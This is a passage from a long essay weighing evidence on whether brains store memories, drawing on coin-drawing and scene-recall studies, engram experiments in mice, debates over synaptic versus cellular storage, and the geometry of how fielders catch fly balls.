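The 16 students who drew the penny first scored 28%, lower than in 1979, on a strict measure that required each feature to be present and in its correct position. Across all 32 students, the dime scored 69% and the penny 29% on the same measure, so one minute of deliberate study led to better recall than years of handling pennies. A lenient measure that ignored position gave 81% for the dime and 61% for the penny. The students knew much of what is on a penny but not where it goes, although having just studied a dime with nearly the same inscriptions helped some of them.

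Half the students drew the dime both right after studying it and a week later. Their strict score fell from 84% to 54%, but their lenient score fell only from 88% to 76%, so they forgot where the features were faster than they forgot the features themselves. Students who first drew the dime after a week still did better on it than on the penny. A few had guessed that the dime would come up again, and three had tried to remember it, so the scores after a week may be slightly high.

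Marmie and Healy (2004), in *Memory for common objects*, then varied the study time between 15 seconds and a minute, and found that people recalled the dime better after even 15 seconds of study than they recalled the unstudied penny. They attributed the poor recall of familiar coins to incidental exposure, not to how coins look.

These results support Epstein's observation that seeing an object thousands of times doesn't mean people can draw it accurately, but they undermine the use he makes of it. Brains can retain this kind of detail for at least a week after a short look, so inaccurate penny drawings are weak evidence of what brains can retain. The drawings mostly reflect what people had paid attention to.

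### A coin that nobody has seen

If people really kept nothing, their mistakes ought to be fairly haphazard. The mistakes they make with coins are surprisingly regular.

Rubin and Kontis (1983), in *A schema for common cents*, asked 125 students to draw both sides of a penny, a nickel, a dime and a quarter. For each coin, the researchers combined the items students drew most often, in their most common positions, into a typical "heads" side. Apart from the portrait and the value, all four composites had the same layout, with a head in the middle, the date, "In God We Trust" and the coin's value. No real American coin looked like this. The heads side of all four real coins had the word "Liberty", which the students mostly left out, and did not show the value. On the penny, 70 students drew Abraham Lincoln facing left and only 42 drew him facing right, as he does on the real coin.

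The researchers then asked 75 other students to design a new coin, worth 2, 7 or 20 cents, that would fit in with the existing ones. The most popular design had exactly the same layout. Students who were supposedly remembering four real coins drew more or less the same thing as students who were inventing a new one.

Rubin and Kontis conclude that people have a schema for coins, a general outline with slots that they fill with likely items. People seem to feel that every slot must be filled. A few students who couldn't think of an inscription wrote things like "Have a nice day", which they must have known was wrong. The students also knew some things about particular coins. On the tails side, 82 of them correctly put a columned building on the penny, and 86 correctly put a bird on the quarter.

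A programmer short of space might store coins in the same way, with one template for all of them and a brief note of what is special about each. The program would draw a convincing 7-cent coin, but it would also make the students' mistakes, because it would use the template wherever it had no note. A behaviourist could fairly describe the same pattern as generalising from one coin to others, but generalising requires the brain to keep something that reflects what coins have in common, and this is hard to distinguish from a schema.

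Rubin and Kontis point out that they inferred the schema from grouped data, so perhaps no single student had all of it and it emerged only when they pooled many partial ones. The similarity across four coins and an invented one makes a shared outline likely, but it doesn't show what is in any one student's mind.

They also have a sensible explanation of why the record is so thin. People remember roughly what they need to know to spend coins. They tell coins apart by size, colour and edge, and have no use for the inscriptions. When the US Mint issued the Susan B. Anthony dollar, people confused it with the quarter, which was close in size and colour but had a quite different design.

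### Drawing a kitchen after ten seconds

Coins are an unusual test because people see them often but rarely look at them closely. Bainbridge, Hall and Baker (2019), in *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall*, studied the reverse case. Thirty people looked for ten seconds at each of 30 photographs, which showed different kinds of places, such as a kitchen or a golf course. They knew that a memory test was coming but not what kind. They then spent 11 minutes repeating strings of digits, a difficult task which was meant to stop them rehearsing descriptions of the scenes. Finally, they drew as many of the photographs as they could, in as much detail as possible.

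Participants drew an average of 12.1 of the 30 photographs, with individuals ranging from 5 to 20, and included an average of 151 objects per person across their drawings. The researchers recruited thousands of online raters, who did not know how each drawing was made. Some raters tried to match each drawing to one of three photographs of the same kind of place, so that a drawing of a generic kitchen would do no better than chance. Others checked each drawing for each object in the photograph, listed objects that did not belong, or marked where each object was.

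Three more groups served as controls, which a classroom exercise lacks. One drew each photograph one second after seeing it, one copied the photographs while looking at them, and one drew from a name such as "kitchen" without ever seeing the photographs.

| How people drew the scene | Raters who picked the right photograph (chance is 33%) | Share of the photograph's objects in the drawing |
|---|---|---|
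| From memory, after the 11-minute task | 84% | 37% |
| From memory, one second later | 96% | 42% |
| Copying the photograph | 93% | 52% |
| From the name of the place only | 31% | 27% |

The bottom row shows that someone who knows only that the scene is a kitchen will get about a quarter of the objects right from general knowledge, because kitchens tend to contain the same things. People drawing from memory did better than that, and raters could tell which kitchen they had seen. Over the whole experiment, they drew fewer than two objects each that weren't in the photographs, while people working from names drew 58. The people working from names presumably made more drawings, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

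The objects were also in roughly the right places. People drawing from memory misplaced them by about 7% of the picture's width and 10% of its height, compared with about 5% and 7% for people copying the picture. Random placement would have been off by around 30% in each direction.

Even the copiers left out nearly half the objects with the photograph in front of them, so a detail missing from a drawing is weak evidence that it is missing from memory. The fair comparison is between drawings made from memory and copies made by similar people. By that measure, drawings made after 11 minutes included most of what people draw while looking. This applies only to the photographs people managed to draw from memory, and they drew nothing for more than half of the photographs they had seen.

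### People who cannot picture things

Epstein explains Hyun's drawing by saying that she could partly re-experience seeing a dollar bill. This leads to a prediction about people who say they never have such experiences. People with aphantasia cannot voluntarily form mental images, although their sight and general knowledge are normal.

In *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing* (Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues, 2020), 61 people with aphantasia and 52 people with ordinary imagery studied three photographs for ten seconds each, without knowing what would come next. They drew the photographs from memory with a computer mouse, took a recognition test and then copied the photographs as a check on drawing skill. The groups' copies did not differ reliably, with 20.1 objects per photograph for those with aphantasia and 18.0 for the others. From memory, those with aphantasia drew fewer objects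 per photograph, 5.0 against 6.3. But they placed the objects they drew just as accurately, and they invented fewer objects.

The groups weren't perfectly matched. The people with aphantasia came mostly from online forums on the subject and were about ten years older on average, and participants were grouped by their answers to a questionnaire about their own experience. The drop in objects still suggests that mental imagery helps people draw from memory, as Epstein's account implies. But people who report no images at all drew five objects in accurate positions, so they must have relied on something other than re-experiencing the scene. Part of what they relied on may have been verbal, since 30% of their drawings from memory had written labels, against 16% in the other group, even though writing with a mouse is laborious.

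### Recognising and recalling

Recall means producing something from memory, and recognition means judging whether one has met it before. Epstein says that people are much better at recognition, which merely requires being conscious of having had the experience before. But this understates what recognition requires. To know that one picture is familiar and a very similar one is not, a person must have been changed by seeing the first picture in some way that depends on its details.

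*Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) measured how much detail people remember from pictures. Fourteen people looked at pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, and tried to remember the details. Afterwards they saw pictures in pairs and chose the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another example of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. Guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't remember, they remembered the necessary detail about three times out of four in the last two comparisons.

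While viewing the objects, participants did not know which ones they would be tested on or what the alternatives would be, so doing well required taking in many details of each object.

Brady and colleagues also expressed the result in bits. Their simple model gives every picture a random code, and errors happen when two pictures get the same one. To match people's performance on different kinds of object, the model needs 13.8 bits per picture. It needs two more bits to distinguish examples of the same kind and another two to distinguish states of the same object, for a total of 17.8 bits, or about 228,000 distinct codes. This is Shannon information and measures only how much people can tell apart. The researchers warn that their data don't reveal the format of the memories, and they warn against taking the data as evidence of photographic memory. They therefore agree with Epstein about the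 photograph, but their results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing is stored.

The size of this capacity depends on the test. According to the review *Keeping it real* (2021), other ways of testing memory suggest that people remember fewer pictures, but their memories of those pictures are not significantly less detailed.

Remembering visual detail may not even require deliberate effort. *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye* (Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz, 2017) reports an experiment in which people watched a rapid stream of object pictures, each shown for half a second with a word printed over it. They were asked to spot repeated words and weren't told that a memory test would follow. They still recognized the pictures they had seen at well above chance, even when they had to rely on details to choose. The textbook explanation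 of the penny, that people never take in its details at all, therefore looks too simple. People probably do take in some detail without attention, but not enough to tell a real penny from a dozen near-copies, let alone to draw one.

People can also recognise a picture without being able to draw it from memory. In the scene-drawing study of 2019, people recognised 91% of the photographs they had seen and wrongly accepted 10% of similar ones, though they had drawn fewer than half from memory. The photographs they recognised most often were not the ones they drew most often. When the researchers named one telling object from each missing scene, such as the bed in a bedroom, people drew another 5.7 photographs on average, and raters matched these drawings to the photographs about as well as the earlier ones. A student who can't remember something at the blackboard may therefore need a hint. Epstein's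 exercise can't show this, because the only hint students get is the bill itself.

### Changed, or stored?

Epstein anticipates the objection that Hyun had never tried to memorise a dollar bill and might have drawn it accurately if she had. Even then, he says, her brain would not have stored an image of it. She would just be better prepared to draw it, as a pianist who practises a concerto plays it better "without somehow inhaling a copy of the sheet music."

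Given this reply, no drawing could count against Epstein's view, because a bad one would mean that nothing is stored and a good one would mean only that the student was well prepared. Hyun's drawing therefore doesn't support that view either. Epstein's conclusion has to rest on what he means by "stored".

Epstein is right that there is no sheet music in a pianist's head, but there is none on a vinyl record of the concerto either, and the record still stores the music. The shape of its groove depends on the sounds, and a record player can turn that shape back into sound. So the absence of a copy in the original format doesn't show that nothing is stored. Stored information doesn't have to be in one place either. Shallit points out that an artificial neural network can store a face across many of its connections, so that damage to some of them doesn't erase it.

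The comparison with the pianist is also weaker than it seems. A pianist spends months practising the movements of the performance, so "better prepared to play" describes the result well. The people who drew kitchens and bedrooms had ten seconds to look and did not know they would have to draw anything. Those ten seconds also let them pick the photograph out from similar ones and, in some cases, label its contents in words. It is awkward to call this a skill at drawing, since they had not practised drawing the scene, and the change also supported several other tasks that had the scene in common with the drawing.

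Not every lasting change should count as storage. A guitarist's calluses don't store songs, because they would be much the same whatever the guitarist had played. But the change in Hyun's brain, like the change in Tolman's rats, depended on what she had experienced. If dollar bills carried a different portrait, she would presumably have tried to draw that one. Unless storage means something more than this, "changed so that she can draw it" and "stored, incompletely" describe the same facts.

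Epstein's wording has some merit, because "stored" and "retrieved" suggest an item that lies untouched until someone fetches it, which poorly describes how people remember. People forgot the positions on the dime within a week but remembered the inscriptions. Drawings of real coins combined memory with a general idea of a coin, and people drawing them probably can't tell which part is which. They probably put much of the drawing together as they draw. How the brain does this physically is a separate question. But a program with a template and a few notes also puts its coins together as it draws, so this is a reason to stop picturing memory as a filing cabinet, not to deny that anything is kept.

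Epstein could still say that the person remembers, rightly or wrongly, and that the brain only changes. On that view it makes no sense to call a record in the brain accurate or mistaken, since only observers compare drawings with bills. But people can also check their own drawings. After Marmie and colleagues' students had drawn a penny, 16 of the 32 looked at a real one that same day to see how well they had done. They took their drawings to be about the penny, and they knew the drawings might be wrong.

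## Does the brain store memories?

Someone who can draw a particular kitchen 11 minutes after looking at it for ten seconds must have kept something from that look. Epstein can accept this, but he objects to calling it storage. He says that a singer doesn't retrieve a song, just as he doesn't retrieve finger movements when he taps on a desk. He calls the idea that individual neurons store particular memories "preposterous", and asks how and where the cell would store them. He also thinks the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on retold stories show that people never make a copy of what they hear.

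The comparison with tapping is weak, because anyone with a working hand can tap a desk, but singing a song depends on having come across it before. The question about cells is much better. By 2016 neuroscientists had begun to answer it with experiments on mice, but the essay doesn't mention those experiments.

### Stories that change in the retelling

Bartlett described his experiments in *Remembering* (1932). In the best-known one, people read a Native American tale called "The War of the Ghosts" twice and wrote it down about 15 minutes later. They wrote it down again after gaps of hours to months, and in a few cases years. In the tale, two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and some warriors in a canoe ask them to join a fight. One goes, hears that he has been shot but feels no pain, and decides that his companions are ghosts. He returns home and tells his story. At sunrise something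 black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

Bartlett's readers made the tale shorter and more ordinary. Seal hunting became fishing, canoes became boats, and the ghosts often disappeared. Some readers turned the black thing into foam at the mouth or the man's departing soul. Bartlett concluded that people keep a general impression and a few striking details, then build a story around them from what they know about how stories usually unfold and how people usually behave. Psychologists call this reconstructive memory, and the students who drew the same imaginary layout for four different coins were probably doing much the same.

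Researchers who look for memories in particular cells also accept that memory is constructive. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, call it "constructive in nature" and cite Bartlett's book when explaining why memories are so easy to alter.

Epstein makes two mistakes in his use of Bartlett. First, he says that people's versions of a story diverge more and more over time, but Bartlett found this mainly when people retold the story rarely. When they retold it often, their version soon settled and then changed little. Second, even the distorted versions were recognisably about young men, a river, a fight and a death, and no one could have written them without retaining something of the tale. Bartlett himself was willing to speak of memory traces, as long as they weren't thought of as completed at one moment, stored, and later retrieved unchanged.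 This puts him closer to Epstein than to the filing-cabinet picture, but he didn't deny that something lasts.

### Marking the cells

In 1904 the German zoologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" for the lasting physical change that makes a particular memory possible. For about a century, researchers could not test the idea directly because they could not pick out the cells involved in one memory from millions of others. Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a way to mark those cells and switch them on again.

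The method depends on a gene called *c-fos*, which neurons turn on when they have just been very active. The researchers used mice in which the switch for *c-fos* also makes the cell produce an extra protein, which turns on any suitable gene they supply. They injected a virus carrying such a gene into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where a given place activates only 2–4% of the main type of cell. The gene makes channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes neurons fire under blue light. The researchers can therefore use light to control neurons that were active during an earlier experience.

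On its own, this would mark every cell that was ever active. But the drug doxycycline stops the extra protein from working, so no cells are marked while the mice have it in their food. The researchers remove it shortly before the experience they want to study and put it back afterwards. An optical fibre fixed above the dentate gyrus then delivers the light.

Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, put 12 mice in one box, A, for five days and confirmed that the light had little effect on them. They then withdrew the drug for two days and gave the mice electric shocks, paired with a tone, in a different box, B. Frightened mice freeze, so the share of time they spend motionless measures their fear. Back in box A, where they had never been shocked, the mice froze about 15% of the time when the light was on and significantly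 less when it was off.

The experiment's conclusion depends mostly on its control groups, which showed that light had to reach cells active during the frightening experience to make mice freeze. Twelve mice went through the same procedure without shocks. The researchers marked about as many cells in them, but light did not make them freeze. Light also had no effect on 12 shocked mice whose marked cells glowed but lacked the light-sensitive protein. In another five mice, the researchers marked the cells active in a harmless box, C, and then shocked the mice in box B with the drug back in their food. Light on the box C cells didn't produce fear either, although these mice had learned to fear box B.

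Freezing 15% of the time is much less than the 60% or so typical of mice returned to the box where they received shocks. This was partly because two days without the drug also marked cells from unrelated activity. With one day instead of two, freezing rose to about 25%, and with fibres on both sides of the brain it rose to about 35%. In the reverse experiment, silencing the marked cells with light while mice were remembering weakened their fear, according to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review.

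### Fear of a harmless box

The light in Liu's experiment might have set off fear without any memory of a place. The 2013 experiment by Ramirez and colleagues makes this much less likely. They withdrew the drug while mice explored box A, which marked the cells active there. The next day they put the mice in box B and shocked them while shining light on the box A cells. On the following days, with no light, the mice froze in box A, where they had never been shocked, but froze no more than usual in a third box, C.

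This experiment compared eight mice with six controls whose cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. In a larger version, 11 mice again came to fear box A, but 12 mice without the protein did not, and neither did nine that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. When the researchers marked the cells for box C instead, the mice came to fear box C and not box A. In a separate test, mice that could choose between two connected chambers avoided the one whose cells the researchers had activated during the shocks.

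The fear was about a particular place and was mistaken, so the activity of the box A cells is a strong candidate for a representation.

A behaviourist can still describe the result as pairing, one of the three kinds of experience on Epstein's list. Ramirez and colleagues do so themselves, saying that the light-driven activity took the role that a tone or a place usually plays in conditioning. But they paired the shock with a pattern of activity left over from the day before, and the mouse could not sense box A during the shocks. The pairing could only work because exploring box A had already fixed which cells would respond to it. In the dentate gyrus, box C activated a different set of cells, with an overlap of about 1%, no more than chance would give.

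The same procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, where about 30% of the active cells fired in both boxes. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may depend more on when cells fire than on which ones do. If so, the technique can find memories only in regions where it matters which cells fire.

### Memories that only light could reach

Forming a lasting memory normally requires new proteins, which among other things strengthen the synapses between neurons. In 2015 Tonegawa's group marked the cells that were active while mice underwent fear conditioning in a box. Just afterward, they gave some of the mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production. When returned to the box the next day, these mice froze much less than untreated mice, as if the memory had never formed.

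A day later the researchers put both groups in a different box and turned on the light. The drugged mice froze as much as the others. The day after that, back in the original box without light, the drugged mice again showed little fear. The researchers got the same result in other brain regions and with a second drug. They also tested avoidance instead of freezing. When the light came on in one part of an enclosure, 10 drugged mice and 12 untreated ones avoided that part to about the same degree.

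In untreated mice, the marked cells had stronger synapses than their neighbours and more dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where most such synapses sit. In drugged mice, the marked cells did not differ from their neighbours in either respect. But marked cells in the dentate gyrus were still more likely to connect to marked cells in the next region, CA3, than to unmarked ones. The group proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses help ordinary cues, such as the sight of the box, trigger its recall.

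Recent work supports part of this and limits the rest. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) compared nine untreated mice, eight given anisomycin, and seven given anisomycin and a second drug that blocks protein production at a different step. Light brought back fear in the first two groups, as in 2015, but had no significant effect in the third. Kim and colleagues link this to their earlier study, *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation*. In that study, a single dose of anisomycin stopped synapses between marked cells from growing larger but mostly allowed new ones to form. Blocking protein production for six hours stopped both, and light then failed to bring back the fear. The study also found that fear conditioning increases the density of synapses between marked cells.

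So the 2015 mice had probably not lost all the synaptic changes that learning produces. But marking cells also depends on proteins the cells make soon after learning, so a heavier block could leave fewer cells for the light to activate. Tonegawa's group had checked that its own dose did not have this effect. If the 2026 result holds up, it fits the idea that connections between cells carry the memory, and it is a problem for the view that the memory survives without any synaptic change.

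Ordinary forgetting may work in a similar way. Mice, like people, usually lose memories from infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports an experiment in which researchers marked cells in 17-day-old mice while the mice learned to fear a box. At 63 days old, the mice froze when researchers shone light on those cells. Mice that had been in the box as infants but received no shocks did not respond to the light.

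### When the cells change

Epstein argues against the idea that a memory is stored inside one neuron, but most of these researchers don't believe that. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* describes experiments that triggered recall by stimulating marked cells in several regions. Epstein mentions a study of plane-crash survivors in whom remembering the crash raised activity in many parts of the brain. He treats such findings as a problem for the idea that the brain stores memories, but they are a problem only for the idea that it stores each memory in one place.

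Drift is harder to explain. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Over days and weeks, the cells that fire at a given spot change, even though the surroundings and the animal's behaviour stay the same. If the animal still knows its way around after the active cells change, its memory of the place can't depend on exactly those cells.

Theorists have a fairly simple explanation of how this is possible. If a neuron has to respond with a strength of 10 when two inputs are active together, its synapses can have strengths of 4 and 6, or 7 and 3. The strengths can therefore change without affecting the response, as long as they still add up to 10. With thousands of inputs, there are vastly more such combinations. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, add that changes disrupt some combinations less than others, and that these combinations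 are more common, so random drift tends to lead towards them.

The responses of single cells can also change while the relations between activity patterns stay the same, just as turning a map moves every town but keeps the distances between them the same. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* says that earlier recordings from individual regions fit this kind of change.

The brain may also partly control drift. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments, and drift in CA1 fell markedly. They also found that drift is concentrated around the transitions between episodes rather than building up steadily.

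Some of the reorganisation has effects similar to those Bartlett described. The 2026 review describes work in which newly born neurons in the dentate gyrus rewire the marked circuits of mice over time, as the memory changes from precise to a general gist. Preventing the birth of new neurons kept the memory precise, and promoting it made the mice generalise sooner. This is very different from a person recalling seals as fish, but it suggests how a trace could change over time and still be a trace.

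Researchers who accept drift still think the brain stores memories. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* asked eight scientists to choose between fixed synapses and shifting groups of cells, and none accepted either extreme.

### Between cells or inside them

*What is memory?*, a 2016 collection of short articles by memory researchers, declared a "clear consensus" that engrams lie in particular groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, tested this with a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70%, a large majority but hardly a consensus, agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular details inside cells. Of the researchers they reached, only 12% of the engram specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019),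 in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, call the synaptic view dominant and well supported but not conclusively proved.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King argued that the brain does store memories in their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain*. They think that brains compute, and that computing requires a memory from which later steps can read specific values. For example, a desert ant can walk straight home after wandering about looking for food. If it went 30 metres east and then 10 metres west, it has to use something equivalent to "20 metres east" to get back.

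The strength of a synapse is a poor place to store the number of times two events were paired or the time between them. Suppose a synapse grows by 1 unit when the events occur far apart in time and by 2 units when they occur close together. A strength of 6 could then result from six distant pairings, three close ones or some mixture, and nothing that reads the synapse later could recover either quantity. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* applies the same requirement to time, saying that memory has to carry facts such as durations forward in a form that computations can use.

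One reply is that many synapses together can hold a value that no single synapse holds, as they do in artificial neural networks. Another is that ongoing activity in a circuit could keep the ant's running total for the few minutes it needs. Gallistel and King therefore need a case where neither reply works. The most promising one comes from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

If a tone always comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff arrives. The blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons that fire steadily and inhibit other cells. When the right Purkinje cells pause, the eye closes. Each Purkinje cell receives signals about the tone through roughly 200,000 fibres, according to *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning*. The traditional explanation was that the network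 feeding the Purkinje cell supplies signals with different delays, and that learning picks out those with the right delay.

Fredrik Johansson and colleagues tested this in 2014 by bypassing that network. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* describes how they replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the incoming fibres, and the air puff with stimulation of the climbing fibre, which normally signals it. The Purkinje cell still came to pause at the right time, with its firing lowest about 75 milliseconds before the second stimulus was due, whatever interval they had used. The timing persisted when they blocked inhibition from neighbouring cells, which might otherwise have produced it.

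A weaker synapse would make the cell respond less to its input, but this doesn't explain why the cell pauses for 150 milliseconds after one kind of training and 300 after another. The interval seems to be set inside the cell. The same researchers later found that blocking one type of receptor disrupts the timing, which suggests that a chemical process in the cell serves as the clock. There are still only hypotheses about how it works. The clock may be in the synapses themselves. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) offer a model in which each synapse contains its own timing chemistry.

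This is good evidence that synaptic strength isn't the only thing that stores what an animal learns. It also partly answers Epstein, because a fact about the past, a duration, apparently makes a lasting difference to a single neuron. It doesn't show that single neurons store stories or faces, since a reflex timed in fractions of a second is a very simple memory. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) also point out in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* that the molecular view still lacks a clear account of how the brain would read such a store.

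Mace and colleagues doubt that all memories have to be stored in the same way. DNA has a single format because organisms must pass it on when they reproduce, but nothing similar forces all memories into one format. Synapses could hold a memory early on and molecules later, or different species and brain systems could use different methods.

### Contents or dispositions

Finding the right synapses or molecules might not settle the philosophical question of whether a memory trace has content or is only a disposition to remember.

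On the first view, a trace is about something even when nobody is remembering it, just as a map shows where a river runs even when nobody is reading it. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher defended a view of this kind in 1966, arguing that the structure of a trace must correspond to the structure of what the person experienced. They imagined a painter who paints a farmyard he believes he made up, but his parents recognise it as one he saw as a child. They thought that if he was remembering, something in him must have preserved the details of the scene.

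On the second view, a trace is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. The glass will shatter if someone drops it because of how its molecules are arranged, but an unbroken glass contains no picture of the pieces. Similarly, a trace is whatever makes the brain produce a certain pattern of activity when something prompts it, and only the activity is about the past. Mace and colleagues lean toward this view, since they define an engram by what it does and identify the memory with the process of recall. Rugg and Renoult (2025) apparently do too, since they hold that hippocampal engrams encode patterns of activity in the cortex that represent an episode only "when active". Epstein's claim that people are changed so that they can sing a song also treats memory as a disposition, though he combines it with the much less plausible claim that researchers have nothing to find.

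If traces have content in Martin and Deutscher's sense, differences between memories should correspond systematically to differences between traces. A scientist who understood the system could in principle work out a memory from a brain at rest. Several processes should also be able to use the same trace for different purposes. If traces are only dispositions, their parts need not match parts of the memory, and the same synapses might produce something quite different in another brain. A scientist might then be able to identify the memory only by letting the rest of the brain respond to the trace.

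Epstein predicts the latter, saying that a snapshot of all 86 billion neurons would mean nothing outside the body of the brain that produced it. Neuroscientists are divided. In the 2025 survey, about 46% thought that someone could in principle read at least one non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain, molecules included, and 32% thought not. Many also said that a reader might need other data, such as recordings of changing activity or information about the animal's experiences.

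Epstein's argument is weaker when he contrasts computers, which keep their data with the power off, with brains, which have no off switch. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that patients keep their long-term memories through operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation, which can silence activity throughout the brain. Memory traces, whatever they are, therefore don't need constant activity to last. Both views can accept this, because a disposition can also last without activity, just as a glass stays fragile when nothing is striking it.

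The experiments with light do not distinguish between them. A mouse's freezing is weak evidence of what, if anything, it remembers. As The Transmitter notes, the marked cells may contain the information or merely trigger recall in other cells that do. The cells for box A might work like the number on a library catalog card, which leads to one particular book without containing any of its story. They would still be specific to box A, and activating them during a shock would still make the mouse fear that box.

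In a 2015 experiment, drugged mice no longer tended to freeze in the box where they had received shocks, but stimulation with light showed that something had remained. A defender of the disposition view can reply that the drug left the disposition intact and blocked its usual trigger, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile although it won't break when dropped. Drift is a problem for the view that a particular cell permanently stands for a particular part of a memory, but not if the content lies in relations across many cells.

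The Purkinje cell probably offers the best chance of a test, because a duration is a single quantity. If researchers found the chemical state that sets the length of the pause, they could adjust it to a value the animal had never learned and see whether the pause changed to match. They could then check whether any other process in the brain can use the same value, as Gallistel's argument requires. If the pause matched and another process could use the value, it would be hard to deny that the state stands for a duration. If only the pause matched, the cell would have an adjustable tendency to pause, and whether to call that a stored duration would be mostly a choice of words.

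## Can a fielder catch a ball without computing?

Epstein's favourite example is about action rather than memory. A batter hits a baseball high into the air, and a distant fielder runs to the right spot and catches it. For most of its flight, the ball looks tiny and is too far away for the fielder to use the cues that help people judge nearby things, such as the difference between the two eyes' views.

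The traditional explanation is that fielders predict where the ball will land. Andrew Wilson and Sabrina Golonka, psychologists whom Epstein cites with approval, describe this account in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013). In the version B. V. H. Saxberg proposed in 1987, the fielder perceives the ball's initial speed, direction and angle and uses them to run an internal simulation of projectile motion. The fielder then runs to the predicted spot and waits.

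In the rival account, fielders run so that the ball's image keeps moving in a certain way, which brings them to the right place without their knowing in advance where the ball will come down. Epstein calls this strategy "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms".

### Gibson's ecological approach

The rival account comes from the ecological approach, which the American psychologist James Gibson set out in books published in 1966 and 1979. Gibson held that animals act on structure in their surroundings, without building inner models of the world. The psychologist David Lee worked out a simple example in 1976. If the image of an approaching ball is 2 degrees wide and growing by 1 degree a second, the ball will arrive in about two seconds, whatever its size, speed and distance.

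Gibson spoke of information, by which he meant patterns in light or sound that are reliably tied to something in the world and that an animal can detect by looking and moving around. Epstein denies that people are born with information or ever develop it, so he goes further than the tradition he appeals to.

Anthony Chemero extended Gibson's ideas to thinking in general in his 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*. Wilson and Golonka turned them into a research procedure. They suggest describing a task as the person faces it, listing what the person could use in the brain, body and surroundings, working out how these could combine to do the task, and testing whether people do it that way. Catching suits this procedure because rival accounts can be made to predict different running paths.

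### A ball hit straight at the fielder

The physicist Seville Chapman published the simplest rule in 1968. It uses the angle α between the horizontal and the line from the fielder's eye to the ball. The tangent of α is the ball's height above the eye divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. The rule is easiest to explain if there is no air resistance and the ball starts at eye height.

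The ball leaves the bat with horizontal speed *u* and upward speed *v*. After *t* seconds it has travelled a distance *ut*, and its height is *vt* − ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It comes back down after *T* = 2*v*/*g* seconds, so its height can also be written as ½*g* × *t* × (*T* − *t*). If the fielder is standing exactly where the ball will land, the ball still has *u*(*T* − *t*) to travel. Dividing height by distance gives

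tan α = ½*g* × *t* × (*T* − *t*) / *u*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*u*

The remaining time cancels out. From the landing point, the tangent therefore grows by the same amount every second until the ball arrives.

Suppose both speeds are 20 metres a second and *g* is 10 metres per second squared. The ball stays up for four seconds and lands 80 metres away. After one, two and three seconds it is 15, 20 and 15 metres high. Fielders standing still at three distances would see this:

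| Distance from the batter | Tangent after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Growth | Where to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Steady | Stay put |
| 90 m | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Slowing | In |
| 70 m | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | Speeding up | Back |

The rule is to keep the tangent growing steadily by running in when its growth slows and back when it speeds up. If the fielder at 90 metres runs in at 2.5 metres a second from the moment of the hit, the tangent grows steadily, reaching 0.22, 0.44 and 0.67 after one, two and three seconds. After four seconds the fielder has run ten metres and meets the ball.

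This works because the tangent of the angle of gaze is the ball's height above the eye divided by its horizontal distance. As the ball comes down to eye level, that height shrinks to zero, so the tangent can keep growing steadily only if the distance shrinks to zero too. Fielders who hold the growth steady to the end therefore arrive where the ball is, without needing to know its speed, the strength of gravity or the landing point. This reasoning doesn't assume that the ball's path is a perfect parabola, so the rule also works with wind and air resistance, provided the fielder can run fast enough.

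Psychologists call the strategy optical acceleration cancellation, because the fielder cancels any speeding up or slowing down in the tangent's growth. McLeod and Dienes (1996) filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards for balls and found that they ran at speeds that kept the tangent growing steadily. The fielders reached the landing point just as the ball did, whereas a fielder who had predicted that point could have got there early and waited.

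Fielders' mistakes also offer clues to how they catch. Very high balls over the infield can spin so strongly that their paths loop or double back near the top, and even professionals sometimes run back and forth under them. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) argues that these paths mislead fielders who use Chapman's rule, sending them one way and then the other.

### Balls hit to the side

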